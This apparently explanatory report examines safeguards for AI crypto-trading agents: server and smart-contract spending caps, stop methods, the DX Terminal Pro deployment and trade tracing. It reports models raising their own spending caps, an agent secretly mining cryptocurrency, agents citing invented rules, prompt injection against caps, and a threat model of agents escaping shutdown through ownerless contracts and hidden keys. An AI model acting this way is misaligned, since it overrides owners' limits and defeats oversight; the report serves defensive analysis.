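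Customers can now set a maximum size for each trade, such as 100 dollars, and a maximum for all trades over 24 hours. They can also turn on "auto-stop", which halts the agent's trading once the portfolio has lost a chosen percentage. A fourth control, over whether the agent may trade crypto, shares or derivatives, was not yet available in November.

Coinbase's servers enforce the limits, and customers change them in the app or on the website after logging in with a password and a second proof of identity, as The Paypers reported. The agent can look up its limits but can't edit them. If a prompt injection convinces the agent that its cap is 50,000 dollars, the server still refuses any order above the real cap.

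This protection fails if the agent can act as its owner. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 test in which nine of ten models raised their own spending cap at least once when they could reach the approval channel. Owners should therefore approve changes through a device and an account that the agent can't use.

Coinbase checks every new or edited order against both caps. The 24-hour cap is a rolling one, which avoids the midnight problem described earlier. However, an owner who sets no limits gets none, and the caps have several gaps:

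- Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it, without fees. An order for 0.2 ether valued at 500 dollars will cost 510 if the price rises by 2% before it fills. An order for 500 dollars' worth of ether avoids this problem.
- The caps don't apply to closing a position. This is sensible, since a cap that blocked exits could trap the agent in a losing trade.
- They don't apply to transfers between the customer's own portfolios either. An owner who lets the agent use two portfolios should count the money in both as at risk.
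- The agent can buy market data from a list of approved suppliers for up to 5 USDC per payment. If no other control intervened, an agent stuck in a loop could spend 1,000 USDC on 200 purchases.

The agent has no tool for withdrawing money from Coinbase, so apart from these data purchases it can lose money only through trading and fees. The customer bears those losses, even if the agent misunderstood an instruction.

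### Circle's spending policies

Circle's agent wallets hold tokens on a blockchain, but the company checks the agent's requests against the owner's policy. According to Circle, an owner who sets limits must set caps per transaction, per day, per week and per month. If the owner sets none, the default is 100 USDC a month, which is safer than Coinbase's default of no cap. If a general limit and a limit for one blockchain both cover a transaction, the stricter one applies, unlike in Wang's system.

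Circle also counts a token allowance at its full amount as soon as the agent requests it. If the daily cap is 2,000 USDC, the agent can't grant an exchange an allowance of 10,000 to swap 500. A cap that counted only transfers would allow this. But Circle's caps cover only USDC and EURC, its euro stablecoin, so they don't limit how much ether the agent can sell after buying it.

Circle asks the owner to confirm each policy change. To edit a list of permitted addresses, the owner must reset the existing rules for that blockchain and then enter the new ones. The agent should be idle between these two steps, because the old list no longer protects the wallet.

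A new policy also doesn't cancel token allowances the agent has already granted. Circle checks only requests that pass through its own system. If the agent granted an exchange an allowance of 1,500 USDC last month and the exchange hasn't used it, the exchange can still take the 1,500 USDC after the owner cuts the daily cap to 10 USDC.

### Servers and smart contracts compared

| | Limits on a company's servers | Limits in a smart account |
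|---|---|---|
| Trust | The owner relies on the company to apply the rules | Anyone can read the code, but it may have bugs or a developer who can replace it |
| Speed | A change can take effect as soon as the server saves it | A change waits for the next block and costs a fee |
| Reversibility | The company may be able to freeze money or correct its own records | Nobody can undo a completed trade, though some issuers can freeze their tokens |
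| Coverage | Everything the agent trades through the company, but nothing elsewhere | Every transaction from the account, but not tokens that others take through an allowance |

The difference in speed matters most during an attack. Ethereum adds a new block about every 12 seconds, and a thief who sees the owner's cancellation waiting in the pool of pending transactions can offer a higher fee to get one more trade processed first. The spending cap still applies to that trade, so a thief who has already used $1,500 of a $2,000 allowance can take only another $500.

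A server can react faster, but the owner can't use it during an outage. If Coinbase's systems fail, the agent probably can't trade either, but prices keep changing and the owner can't sell. The owner of a smart account can send an instruction through any working wallet software.

Server limits can also cover assets that a smart contract can't control. Coinbase's caps, for example, apply to shares and futures as well as cryptocurrency, while a contract on Ethereum can't restrict a share account. An owner whose agent uses both Coinbase and an Ethereum contract needs two sets of limits, and should add them together to work out the most that the agent can lose in a day.

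### Five ways to stop an agent

| Method | What it ends | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The agent's right to trade, at a time set in advance | Anything the agent has bought, and its token allowances |
| Revocation | The agent's right to trade, when the owner acts | The same |
| Pause | New trades, until the owner allows them again | The same, plus a working key |
| Loss threshold | New trades, after a loss of a set percentage | The assets that lost value |
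| Liquidation | Exposure to the market, by selling the assets | The loss so far, plus fees and slippage |

Expiry is the only one of these that needs neither a working alarm nor an alert owner. Circle's agent wallets have time-limited sessions. In the 36-hour theft described earlier, a session key that expired after the first 12 hours would have cut the loss under a rolling daily cap from 4,000 dollars to 2,000. But an agent with a loan may lose its right to trade just when it needs to repay.

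The owner can revoke an agent's access to Coinbase by removing the connection in the account's security settings. Deleting the chat or uninstalling the agent's instructions leaves the connection valid. After revoking access, the owner should check for open orders and, on a blockchain, unused token allowances.

Pausing is better for a false alarm because the owner doesn't have to set everything up again. On Coinbase, a spending limit of zero pauses the agent's orders, but the agent can still cancel existing ones. It may also be able to close positions, since spending limits don't apply to closing them. This helps an honest agent reduce its risk, but an owner who suspects an attack should also revoke its access.

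A vault's pause function should block the agent's trades without blocking the owner's withdrawals. Otherwise an owner who pauses the vault in an emergency can't get the money out.

### A 5% stop and a 12% fall

Spending caps don't limit market losses. A loss threshold is meant to, but it works less well than its percentage suggests.

Auto-stop can act only when the system checks the portfolio's value, so the owner can lose more than the set limit. For example, an agent might put its whole 5,000-dollar portfolio into one token, with auto-stop set at a 5% loss, or 250 dollars. If the token falls by 12% between two checks, auto-stop acts when the portfolio is worth 4,400 dollars, after a loss of 600.

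The loss can be larger if the portfolio was already close to the threshold. If the portfolio starts at *B*, the threshold is *s* and the largest fall between checks is *g*, its value when the stop acts can be as low as *B* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *g*). Here that is 5,000 × 0.95 × 0.88, or 4,180 dollars. More frequent checks reduce *g*, except when the price jumps in a single trade. Spreading the money also reduces the loss. If half the portfolio were in USDC, the 12% fall would leave 4,700 dollars instead of 4,400.

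Auto-stop also doesn't sell anything, so the portfolio still consists entirely of the falling token. The agent can't trade until the owner turns it back on in the app, so the owner has to sell the token. If the token falls by another 20% before then, the portfolio is worth 3,520 dollars.

Restarting the agent can add to the losses. If the 5% loss limit is recalculated from the portfolio's new value at each restart, ten stops reduce 5,000 dollars to 2,994, even if every stop happens exactly on time. An owner who wants a firm limit should also set a limit on total losses, such as ending the experiment permanently if the portfolio falls to 4,000 dollars.

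A smart account can enforce a similar rule with a price oracle, but a contract can't monitor the market between transactions. This hardly matters for a rule that only halts trading, because the account can check its value each time the agent tries to trade. A rule that sells the token needs an outside program to detect the fall and send a transaction, so the token won't be sold if that program is offline.

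Selling has its own costs. In an exchange pool with 100,000 dollars' worth of assets on each side, selling 4,400 dollars of the token would bring in about 4,215 dollars before the exchange's commission. A false alarm also does more damage when the system sells. An attacker who can briefly push down the reported price could trigger the sale and buy the token cheaply. If the rule only halts trading, the owner would miss some trades.

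Borrowed money makes both kinds of stop less reliable. If the agent uses the 5,000 dollars to hold a futures position of 25,000 dollars, a 12% fall costs 3,000 dollars, and the exchange may close the position before the owner's rule acts. On Coinbase, US futures are available only in the customer's default portfolio, so an owner can't keep an agent that trades them in an isolated portfolio.

### Agents that nobody can stop

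All these methods require someone with the power to use them. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that agents with cryptocurrency could cause new kinds of harm because there may be no one with that power. A bank can freeze an account or reverse a mistaken payment, but a blockchain's design makes both difficult.

In their main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. They use this example to describe three problems:

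- **Autonomy:** Nobody may be able to remove the contract. The agent can use the proceeds for other schemes, and the contract can keep attracting victims after the agent itself has stopped.
- **Anonymity:** Investigators may not be able to connect the contract to the agent, and so may not know what to shut down.
- **Automaticity:** A contract can guarantee payment to people who would never trust the agent. Marino and Juels imagine the agent betting on the deaths of politicians and then offering a bounty for killing them. The offer would remain open even if someone shut down the agent.

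Contracts can't be fully automatic in practice when they need an oracle to confirm that someone has done the job, because whoever runs the oracle may refuse to take part or may report falsely. The argument is stronger for services that a computer can verify. Marino and Juels also point out that an honest supplier of computing power might sell to a harmful agent without knowing who the customer was.

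The real incidents they cite are less extreme than the pyramid scheme. An agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. This supports the point that payments are hard to reverse, but an ordinary spending cap would have blocked the transfer. Researchers at Alibaba also found that an agent they were developing had secretly started mining cryptocurrency without being told to. A cap on an official wallet wouldn't help there, since the agent found another way to get money.

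Marino and Juels acknowledge that people already use cryptocurrency for all these crimes, but reply that agents can operate on a larger scale, make their own mistakes, and seek money as a means to another goal. They also accept that blockchains aren't entirely beyond control. Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money can refuse a customer, and the issuers of some stablecoins, such as USDC, can freeze them. An agent that holds only USDC is therefore easier to stop than one that holds ether, which has no issuer. But an agent can swap USDC for ether in seconds, probably before the issuer can decide to freeze its coins.

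### Contracts without owners, and keys that only the agent holds

Many smart contracts store the address of an administrator, who can pause the contract or replace its code. A developer can leave this role out, or give it up later by changing the stored address to one that nobody controls. From then on, nobody can call the administrator's functions, and the contract keeps running for as long as the blockchain does.

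The language model that chooses an agent's trades runs on an ordinary computer. If someone switches off that computer, the agent stops trading, even if its contract has no owner. Other people can still use any contract the agent has created. To escape control, the agent would need both a key that nobody else holds and a computer that nobody can switch off.

Secure hardware can provide the key and hide it even from the machine's operator. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS, which makes software for building agents, and Oasis, a blockchain network. The partnership lets developers run agents on a network of machines with this hardware. Switching off one machine doesn't stop an agent if the network can restart it on another.

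The developer may have a good reason for this design. If outsiders give an agent money to invest, they will want to know that the developer can't take it. A key that the developer can't read gives them this assurance, but it also prevents the developer from rescuing the money if the agent starts making bad trades. If every machine fails and no copy of the key exists elsewhere, the money is lost for good.

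Such an agent still has to pay for its computing. With 5,000 dollars and hosting costs of 100 dollars a month, it could run for 50 months without making a profit. It would stop sooner if it lost money on trades, but a profitable agent could continue indefinitely. The best way to stop it might then be for suppliers to refuse to sell it computing power, if they could identify it.

An owner can prevent much of this by limiting the agent's session key. If the key only allows swaps on one exchange, the agent can't use the owner's account to create a pyramid-scheme contract. Marino and Juels also want researchers to develop off switches for contracts that agents create. An agent acting against its owner could leave the switch out, so the wallet or the blockchain would have to refuse contracts without one.

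### The risks of an off switch

An administrator who has the power to stop a contract can use it for selfish reasons, and a thief who steals the administrator's key gains the same power. If the administrator can also replace the code, the thief can install a version that pays out all the money.

The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts on Ethereum, showed the opposite danger in 2016. According to Oxford Law Blogs' *Law and Autonomous Systems Series*, it raised 150 million dollars, and an attacker diverted 50 million of that. The fund had no manager who could block the theft. Most of Ethereum's users eventually adopted new software that returned the money, but they are unlikely to do that for a 5,000-dollar vault.

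The legal scholar Philipp Paech wrote on Oxford Law Blogs in 2018 that a court can't correct the result of an unstoppable contract and can only order the other party to pay damages, which are worth little if that party is bankrupt. He also worried that many unstoppable contracts acting at once could make a market crash worse. He expected people to adopt "semi-smart" contracts, which would run automatically but have an emergency exit under conditions agreed in advance.

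The danger of the exit depends on what it allows. An administrator who can only halt the agent's trades and return the money to its owners can't steal it, but can still abuse this power. For example, an administrator who has bet against a token could pause a vault so that its owner can't sell. If the token falls by 12% during the pause, an owner with 5,000 dollars in it loses 600. Letting the owner withdraw the token during a pause solves this problem, because the owner can then sell it elsewhere.

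More dangerous powers need stronger safeguards. A vault could let any one of five administrators pause trading but require three to agree and wait a week before replacing the code. A thief with one key could interrupt trading but not take the money. If three administrators conspired, the owners would have a week to notice and withdraw.

### Article 36 of the EU Data Act

Article 36 of the EU Data Act requires some smart contracts to include functions that can stop or interrupt them and a way to terminate transactions. The contracts must also resist errors and manipulation, control who has access, and allow their records and code to be archived. The seller must assess whether a contract meets these requirements and issue a declaration that it does.

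The article applies only to smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. It could cover a contract through which an agent buys market data, but not a vault that only trades tokens. The Act's recital 104, which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces, also excludes software that a firm develops only for its own use. The recital adds that termination implies the consent of both parties to the agreement, so the article doesn't give either party a way to stop the contract alone.

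Even within this narrow field, compliance may be difficult. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *What are the implications of the EU Data Act for smart contract* that a fully decentralised system may have nobody who could operate the switch. The European Commission has proposed deleting the article as part of a wider simplification of digital law. The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the deletion on the grounds that termination may be incompatible with unchangeable public ledgers. In June, the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) opposed the deletion, arguing that contracts for sharing data should remain secure and controllable.

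The deletion isn't yet law, so Article 36 remains in force. The EU adopted the package's AI provisions on 29 June, as Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* explains, but the data provisions are still a proposal. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), published on 24 November, negotiations can't begin until the Parliament has adopted its own position.

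## A 21-day deployment of 3,505 trading agents

Most tests of these controls have used simulations or small sums. The main evidence from live trading comes from DX Terminal Pro, an experiment that the company DXRG ran on the Base network from 26 February to 18 March 2026. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked and what went wrong.

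Owners put ether into 3,505 vaults, each with its own agent. The agents traded 12 memecoins, which are tokens that have no business behind them and whose prices depend mostly on attention. Every swap cost 2.3%, of which 2% was a protocol fee and 0.3% went to the people who supplied the pool's tokens. Buying a token and selling it at the same price therefore cost about 4.5%.

The experiment was also a contest between the tokens. From day 7, DXRG periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value and used the money in that token's pool to buy the leading token. Holders of the eliminated token received some of the leading token as compensation. In its launch announcement, DXRG (2026) warned participants that they could lose everything they deposited.

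All the agents ran on the language model Qwen3-235B. About every five minutes, DXRG's software sent each agent a prompt containing market data, the vault's holdings and the owner's instructions. The agent had to reply with one action: buy, sell or observe (do nothing).

Owners couldn't pick trades, but they could write instructions, change settings, pause the agent, withdraw any ether it wasn't using and order an emergency sale of its tokens.

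### Hard limits and instructions

The vault contract allowed the agent's side only to submit swaps. That side couldn't withdraw money, change the settings or instructions, transfer ownership or call other contracts. The restriction also covered DXRG's own software, which submitted the trades.

Other controls depended on DXRG's servers or on the model itself.

| Control | What applied it | Could the model exceed it? |
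|---|---|---|
| Swaps only | The vault contract | No |
| Maximum trade, from 5% to 100% of the vault's ether | DXRG's software, using a setting stored on the blockchain | No |
| Maximum slippage, from 0.1% to 50% | The same | No |
| Permitted tokens, sufficient balance, well-formed request | DXRG's software | No |
| Five sliders, for activity, risk, trade size, holding time and diversification | The model, which read them in its prompt | Yes |
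| Up to eight written strategies | The model, which read them in its prompt | Yes |

The blockchain also stored the sliders and strategies, but only as a public record. If an owner wrote "never buy POOPCOIN", anyone could read the instruction, but the contract would still have let the agent buy the coin.

Barton and colleagues describe the limits on trade size and slippage as backend constraints. If the vault contract didn't also check these limits, a fault on DXRG's servers could have removed them but not the ban on withdrawals.

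The hard limits also allowed heavy trading. skills.sh's *DX Terminal Pro*, a guide that lets an AI assistant manage a vault, lists seven settings that an owner could change, and none of them capped trading per day. An agent could act up to 15 times an hour, so even with a maximum trade of 5%, it could spend more than half its ether in that time. Fifteen purchases, each using 5% of the remaining ether, would leave 46% unspent. With the maximum at 100%, an agent that kept buying and selling with its whole balance would lose half its money to fees in 30 swaps, or two hours. The prompt told agents to wait about 40 minutes before buying back a token they had just sold, but this was an instruction rather than a hard limit.

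The sliders did change how agents behaved on average. Agents with the highest activity setting traded on 16.8% of their turns, compared with 2.8% for the lowest. The trade-size slider moved the typical purchase from about 2% of the available ether to about 95%. But changing the average does not limit what an individual agent can do. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, a follow-up by the same team (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), found that insistent strategy text raised the trading rate at the lowest activity setting from 1.51% to 3.95% of turns. On DXRG's next platform, where agents traded futures, strategy text routinely overrode the frequency slider.

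That platform also allows a comparison between asking an agent to be careful and forcing it to be. Most of its accounts used pretend money with live prices. DXRG told agents to work out how far the price could move before the exchange would forcibly close a position. Agents that stated this distance chose the same position sizes anyway, and the exchange closed 5.8% of their positions, compared with 1.2% for agents that didn't state it. The calculation probably didn't cause the difference, since agents planning a risky trade may have been more likely to mention the risk.

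Barton and colleagues calculated that automatically closing every position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position, although the agents would still have lost money overall. Such a rule works only if the orders are placed, and during one 48-hour period a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders.

An owner could also undo the separation of powers by accident. The guide on skills.sh tells the owner to give an assistant the owner's private key, which can withdraw ether as well as change settings. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *dx-terminal-pro* (2026), an automated security scan, rated the guide high risk partly for this reason. The vault's restrictions on the trading agent don't apply to that assistant. Few people seem to have used the guide, which had three weekly installs.

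### What 99.9% settlement means

Over the 21 days, DXRG's software called the agents 7.5 million times. These calls led to about 300,000 actions on the blockchain, or one for every 25 calls. The agents traded about $20 million in total, an average of roughly $67 per action. Fees of 2.3% on that volume come to about $460,000.

Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of valid submitted transactions settled. This rate excludes any output that DXRG's software rejected before submission. Suppose agents request 1,000 trades, the software rejects 100 of them as malformed or too large, and 899 of the other 900 settle. The settlement rate would be 99.9%, although 101 of the 1,000 requests failed.

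The figure also doesn't measure profit, because a trade can settle correctly and still lose money. According to the September follow-up, the median vault ended with 0.492 times the money put in, or $2,460 from a $5,000 deposit. Only 16.2% of vaults made a profit.

Owners nevertheless withdrew 4,589 ether, or 92% of the 4,984 they had deposited. This is compatible with a median loss of half, because some large vaults may have done well and some owners may have withdrawn ether that their agents had never traded.

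Neither paper reports a theft from a vault or a serious attempt at one, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the design resists attackers.

### Failures found before launch

DXRG revised its prompt 24 times over about three weeks before the launch. It ran trials with about 2,000 agents at a time and replayed 3,000 recorded situations with different versions of the prompt. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted 4,900 samples of the agents' reasoning by stated motive.

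In 57% of decisions to sell, agents cited rules that nobody had written, such as "Rule A" or "Hierarchy rule #2". The agents could see their own earlier decisions and tended to treat them as precedents. After DXRG removed wording that sounded like law, told agents that past decisions were only context, and banned invented rules and thresholds, the share fell to 3%.

The problem returned in live trading, where Barton and colleagues found invented rules in 13.3% of trades, falling to 6.1% over the three weeks, and in 41% to 54% of decisions not to trade. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which cover only sales, but they suggest that the fix was less complete than it looked in tests. None of the hard limits could have caught this failure, because a sale based on an invented rule is still valid.

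Another failure came from the fee's position in the prompt. When the sentence about the 2.3% fee was in the eighth paragraph, agents mentioned it in 3% of their reasoning. When DXRG moved the same sentence to the first paragraph, the figure rose to 74%. Agents then stopped trading because of fees, which the researchers call fee paralysis. Fees were the main reason for 32.5% of decisions to do nothing. After DXRG put the fee next to the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10% to 50%, that share fell below 10%.

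Agents also read loose guidance as exact targets. One version of the prompt told agents at each activity level to do nothing on at least a given percentage of turns. Agents at level 5, meant to be the most active, traded on only 8.3% of turns, less than those at level 4 (12.9%) or level 3 (10.7%). Replacing the percentages with comparative wording restored the intended order. Agents told to "allocate up to 33%" to a token treated 33% as the goal, and some tried to rebalance towards it on every turn, which would mean paying the fee each time. A hard limit of 33% would keep an agent from exceeding that share, but the agent could still keep rebalancing towards it.

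Explaining the contest better produced the largest change. When the token DOGPANTS crashed before its elimination in a test, agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holders were due compensation. DXRG rewrote the prompt to describe the payout before the crash. The share of ether that agents had put into tokens rose from 42.9% to 78.0%.

Barton and colleagues count this rise as an improvement because the agents were following DXRG's intentions and the owners' settings more closely, but it wasn't necessarily better for the owners. The median vault lost half its value, while an agent that never traded because of fees would have kept all its ether. The 2% protocol fee may also have given DXRG a reason to prefer active agents.

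### When 1,544 agents buy the same token

DXRG left the prompt unchanged during the live run. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour, with a peak of 441 purchases in a minute. The agents didn't communicate, but they all read the same market data, and each purchase raised the price and trading volume that the next agents saw.

Barton and colleagues compare this to human speculators chasing a rising price, but think the shared model, prompt and data probably made it stronger. They can't separate these causes, since no group of agents ran on a different model. The follow-up found that 908 vaults had bought FEET on its launch day. Only 82 still held it when the researchers checked, and 89% of those were losing money.

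Limits on each wallet do little to prevent such a rush. Suppose a token trades in only one pool, which holds 1,000,000 dollars of ether and 1,000,000 tokens, so the price is 1 dollar. Every agent has a hard limit of 500 dollars, and 1,544 of them each spend the full 500 on the token. Under the pricing rule described earlier, and ignoring fees, the price rises to 3.14 dollars. Earlier holders then sell until the price is back at 1 dollar.

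| Buyer | Price paid | Tokens received for $500 | Value when the price is $1 again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $1.00 | 500 | $500 |
| 772nd | $1.92 | 260 | $260 |
| 1,544th | $3.14 | 159 | $159 |

Together the agents spend 772,000 dollars on tokens that end up worth about 436,000. The earlier holders take out the full 772,000. Yet no agent has broken its limit, and no single purchase has moved the price by more than about 0.1%. The limits still serve their main purpose of capping each owner's loss at 500 dollars, but they don't limit the agents' effect on the price or on one another.

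A slippage limit would cancel some of the purchases. At 441 purchases a minute, the price in this pool would initially rise by about 7% in ten seconds, so an agent's purchase with a 3% tolerance and a ten-second-old quote would fail. But the agent could get a new quote on its next turn, five minutes later, and the limit would then apply to that higher price.

Agents can also rush to sell. In the largest case, agents made 438 sales of POOPCOIN, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales. A rule that sells a token after a 5% loss looks prudent for one vault but can make such a rush worse. In the example pool, if 100 vaults each sell 500 tokens at the starting price of 1 dollar, the price falls by about 9%. This drop triggers the same rule in every other vault that bought at 1 dollar.

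DXRG did have one rule aimed at rushes into newly launched tokens. Each purchase could use at most 0.01 ether at first, and this limit rose by 0.01 ether every five minutes until it disappeared after 50 minutes. The rule slowed buyers, but it applied to each purchase separately, so all 3,454 active vaults together could have spent 34.5 ether in their first round.

A rule has to cover the whole pool or platform to limit the total. For example, a pool could halt purchases for ten minutes after the price rises by 20%. Halting sales as well would trap owners who needed to sell.

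Some of the other evidence of herding is less convincing. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. But 300,000 actions over 21 days is an average of about eight per token every ten minutes, and more once DXRG eliminated some tokens, so ten sales in ten minutes could often happen without herding.

The same problem affects a finding that suggests the opposite. The researchers report that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the token, and they take this as a sign that different settings made the agents behave differently. However, trades in a period with 400 purchases and one sale would count toward that figure.

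Vaults also became more alike. On average, two vaults shared 30% of their combined list of tokens at the start and 47% by the end. The eliminations probably caused at least part of this increase by leaving fewer tokens to choose from.

### How far to trust the results

Barton founded DXRG, and all the researchers on both papers belong to its research group. They had access to records that outsiders lack, but they were judging their own product. They do report unflattering results, including the median loss. The follow-up retracts three of the team's earlier findings about the futures platform and acknowledges that the 99.9% figure comes from a single internal source.

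The profit comparisons don't establish that the way owners instructed their agents affected their profits. Owners who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Among 87 owners who used the sliders and strategy page but never the chat, 41% made a profit, compared with 16.2% of all vaults. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, even in a group of 87, although the researchers picked this group because it had the highest rate. More importantly, nobody assigned owners to these groups at random, and people who write precise instructions may also know more about trading, choose better moments to withdraw, or take less risk. Barton and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is observational.

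The results also come from one model in an unusual market, with high fees and tokens that DXRG kept eliminating. A newer model might not do better. In the follow-up, the researchers tested three leading models on 416 recorded situations from the futures platform, and their decisions were statistically indistinguishable in quality. They differed more in consistency. When the researchers repeated a situation three times, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, while two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. If thousands of owners used a more consistent model with similar instructions, herding might worsen.

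Swaps, deposits, withdrawals, settings and strategies are on the public blockchain, and DXRG provides a dashboard for searching the data, so anyone could recalculate the volume, the rush into FEET and the vaults' returns. No outside group appears to have published such an analysis by early December 2026. Outsiders can't check the number of rejected outputs this way because those outputs never reached the blockchain.

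An independent study could also look at why the agents traded so much. According to MEXC's *DX Terminal Pro Review* (2026), DXRG gave participants up to 75 million tokens after the event, weighted 80% by each vault's trading volume. The review is not very reliable, since it lists 16 tokens in the contest, the number planned before launch. But if owners expected this reward, some may have set their agents to trade just to raise their volume, and the $20 million would overstate how much they would otherwise have wanted to trade.

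## Tracing trades to an agent and its owner

After a loss, the owner, a court or a regulator will want to know whose agent made a trade and why. Gong argues that a market needs a way to identify who authorised an agent's action, determine what mandate constrained it and reconstruct it afterwards. A public ledger holds only part of the information needed.

| Question | What the public ledger shows | What else an investigator may need |
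|---|---|---|
| What moved? | Tokens, amounts, addresses and time | An exchange company's records, if the trade took place there |
| Which key authorised it? | A signature | The co-signer's log, if the wallet splits its key |
| Which agent and owner stand behind the key? | Other transactions by the same address | Customer records or a register of agents |
| Why did the agent trade? | Almost nothing | The agent's own logs |

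### The record of one swap

Suppose an agent uses a session key to swap 500 USDC from its owner's smart account for 0.1999 ether. Anyone can look up the transaction on a block explorer, a website that displays the ledger.

The record starts with a block number and the time the trade settled, which is later than when the agent decided to make it. The address listed as the sender belongs to the bundler that submitted the agent's message. The smart account's address appears further down, in the events, which are entries that contracts write as they run. One event shows 500,000,000 units of USDC, or 500 dollars, going from the account to the exchange pool. Another shows the account receiving 0.1999 wrapped ether, a token that stands for ether.

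The transaction's data includes the signature, so an analyst who knows the account's format can tell that the session key signed, not the owner's key. If the wallet splits its key between the agent and a co-signer, the ledger contains one ordinary signature and doesn't show who took part in signing.

A failed swap leaves a record of the attempt and the fee on the ledger, but no token movements. If the policy engine blocks a trade before it is submitted, the ledger has no record of it.

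Sometimes the token movements suggest a motive. *Demystifying Solana Bots* (Zheng, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes a transaction that bought about 23,900 units of the token PAYAI on one exchange for 3.549 wrapped SOL, a token version of Solana's currency, and sold them on another for 3.561. The transaction gained 0.012 SOL before fees, so it was almost certainly arbitrage, or profiting from a price difference between markets. But the record doesn't show whether a person, a fixed rule or a language model chose the trade.

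### From an address to an owner

Analysts start by clustering, or grouping addresses that seem to have the same owner. A single Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses and requires a signature for each, so analysts usually assume that one person holds all the keys. An ordinary Ethereum transaction has only one sender, so analysts look for other links, such as who first sent an address the ether it needs for fees, or which addresses trade at the same times.

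These clues are weaker for agents than for people. If one address sends 0.05 ether to each of 100 new wallets, the wallets may all belong to someone faking trading volume, or they may belong to different customers of a company that hosts agents. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) points out that such companies fund their customers' wallets from a single treasury. Regular timing and high volume don't separate the two cases either, because honest agents also work around the clock. Money that then flows back from the recipients to the same treasury is more suspicious.

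Regulated exchanges check their customers' identities, so if the agent's first ether came from one, the exchange can often name the customer who withdrew it, and a court can order it to do so. That customer paid for the ether but may not control the agent. An agent that receives its money from another unidentified address and trades only on decentralised exchanges may never go through an identity check.

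AI agents can now do some of this tracing. *AMLBench* (2026) tests them on real money-laundering cases. An agent running GPT-6 Astra used 11 rounds and 380,000 tokens of text on a case involving BadgerDAO, and 27 rounds and 2.74 million tokens on one involving AscendEX. These figures measure effort, not accuracy, but they suggest that tracing may become affordable for smaller thefts.

### Sorting 200 Solana bots

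Behaviour can also help identify the software behind an address. Zheng and colleagues took 100 leading addresses from each of two services, Trojan and SolanaMevBot. Trojan is a trading bot that people use through the messaging app Telegram, while SolanaMevBot specialises in arbitrage. The 200 addresses sent 44.1 million transactions in October 2025.

The researchers described each address by how often it sent transactions, how many succeeded, what it paid in fees and how many tokens it used per transaction. An algorithm then grouped similar addresses without using information about which service they came from. It produced four groups and left out 42 addresses that fitted none of them.

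The researchers inspected a sample of addresses from each group. Across three of the groups, 37 of the 38 addresses made round trips like the PAYAI trade. In the fourth, all 15 made one-way trades, mostly on the memecoin platform Pump.fun. Addresses in this group traded about once every 17 minutes on average, and nearly all their transactions succeeded. In one of the arbitrage groups, addresses sent more than one transaction a second, and most had failure rates above 80%.

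The researchers then assigned addresses from February 2026 to the existing groups, using Axiom, another trading service, in place of Trojan.

| Addresses | In the expected type of group | In the other type | Unplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolanaMevBot, October 2025 | 56 | 6 | 38 |
| Trojan, October 2025 | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| SolanaMevBot, February 2026 | 47 | 20 | 33 |
| Axiom, February 2026 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

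Zheng and colleagues report that 90.32% of SolanaMevBot addresses fell in the arbitrage groups, but this excludes the 38 addresses that the method did not place in any group. Of all 100 addresses, 56% fell in the arbitrage groups in October and 47% in February. The method works well for the trading services but much less well for arbitrage bots, whose behaviour varies more and seems to have changed within four months.

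Every address in the study came from a known bot service. The results therefore don't show how often the method would misclassify a person as a bot, or whether it could distinguish a language-model agent from a bot with fixed rules. An agent that trades once a day would also leave little behaviour to analyse.

### A register of agents

Owners could save investigators some of this work by registering their agents. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for this in August 2025, and the standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

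A later standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, describes three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, and whoever holds the token owns the agent. The token points to a file with the agent's name, description and service addresses. The reputation registry stores customer ratings, and the validation registry stores the results of independent checks on the agent's work. The standard does not cover payments or set spending limits, so registering an agent does not restrict what its keys can sign.

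To trace a swap this way, an investigator looks for the trading account among the registered wallets, finds the agent's number, and checks who held the agent's token at the time of the trade, since the owner may have sold it later. This gives the owner's address but not their name. An owner can also leave an agent unregistered, or let it trade from a wallet that isn't in the registry.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 173,473 agent registrations on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain by 13 May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that declared at least one service. Many of the rest were placeholders, including the 53% of Ethereum registrations that had no file at all. However, a trading agent that works only for its owner has no service to advertise, so some of the registrations that declared none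 could belong to real agents.

The first holder of a token may not be the agent's owner. One account associated with the Nookplot platform received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses.

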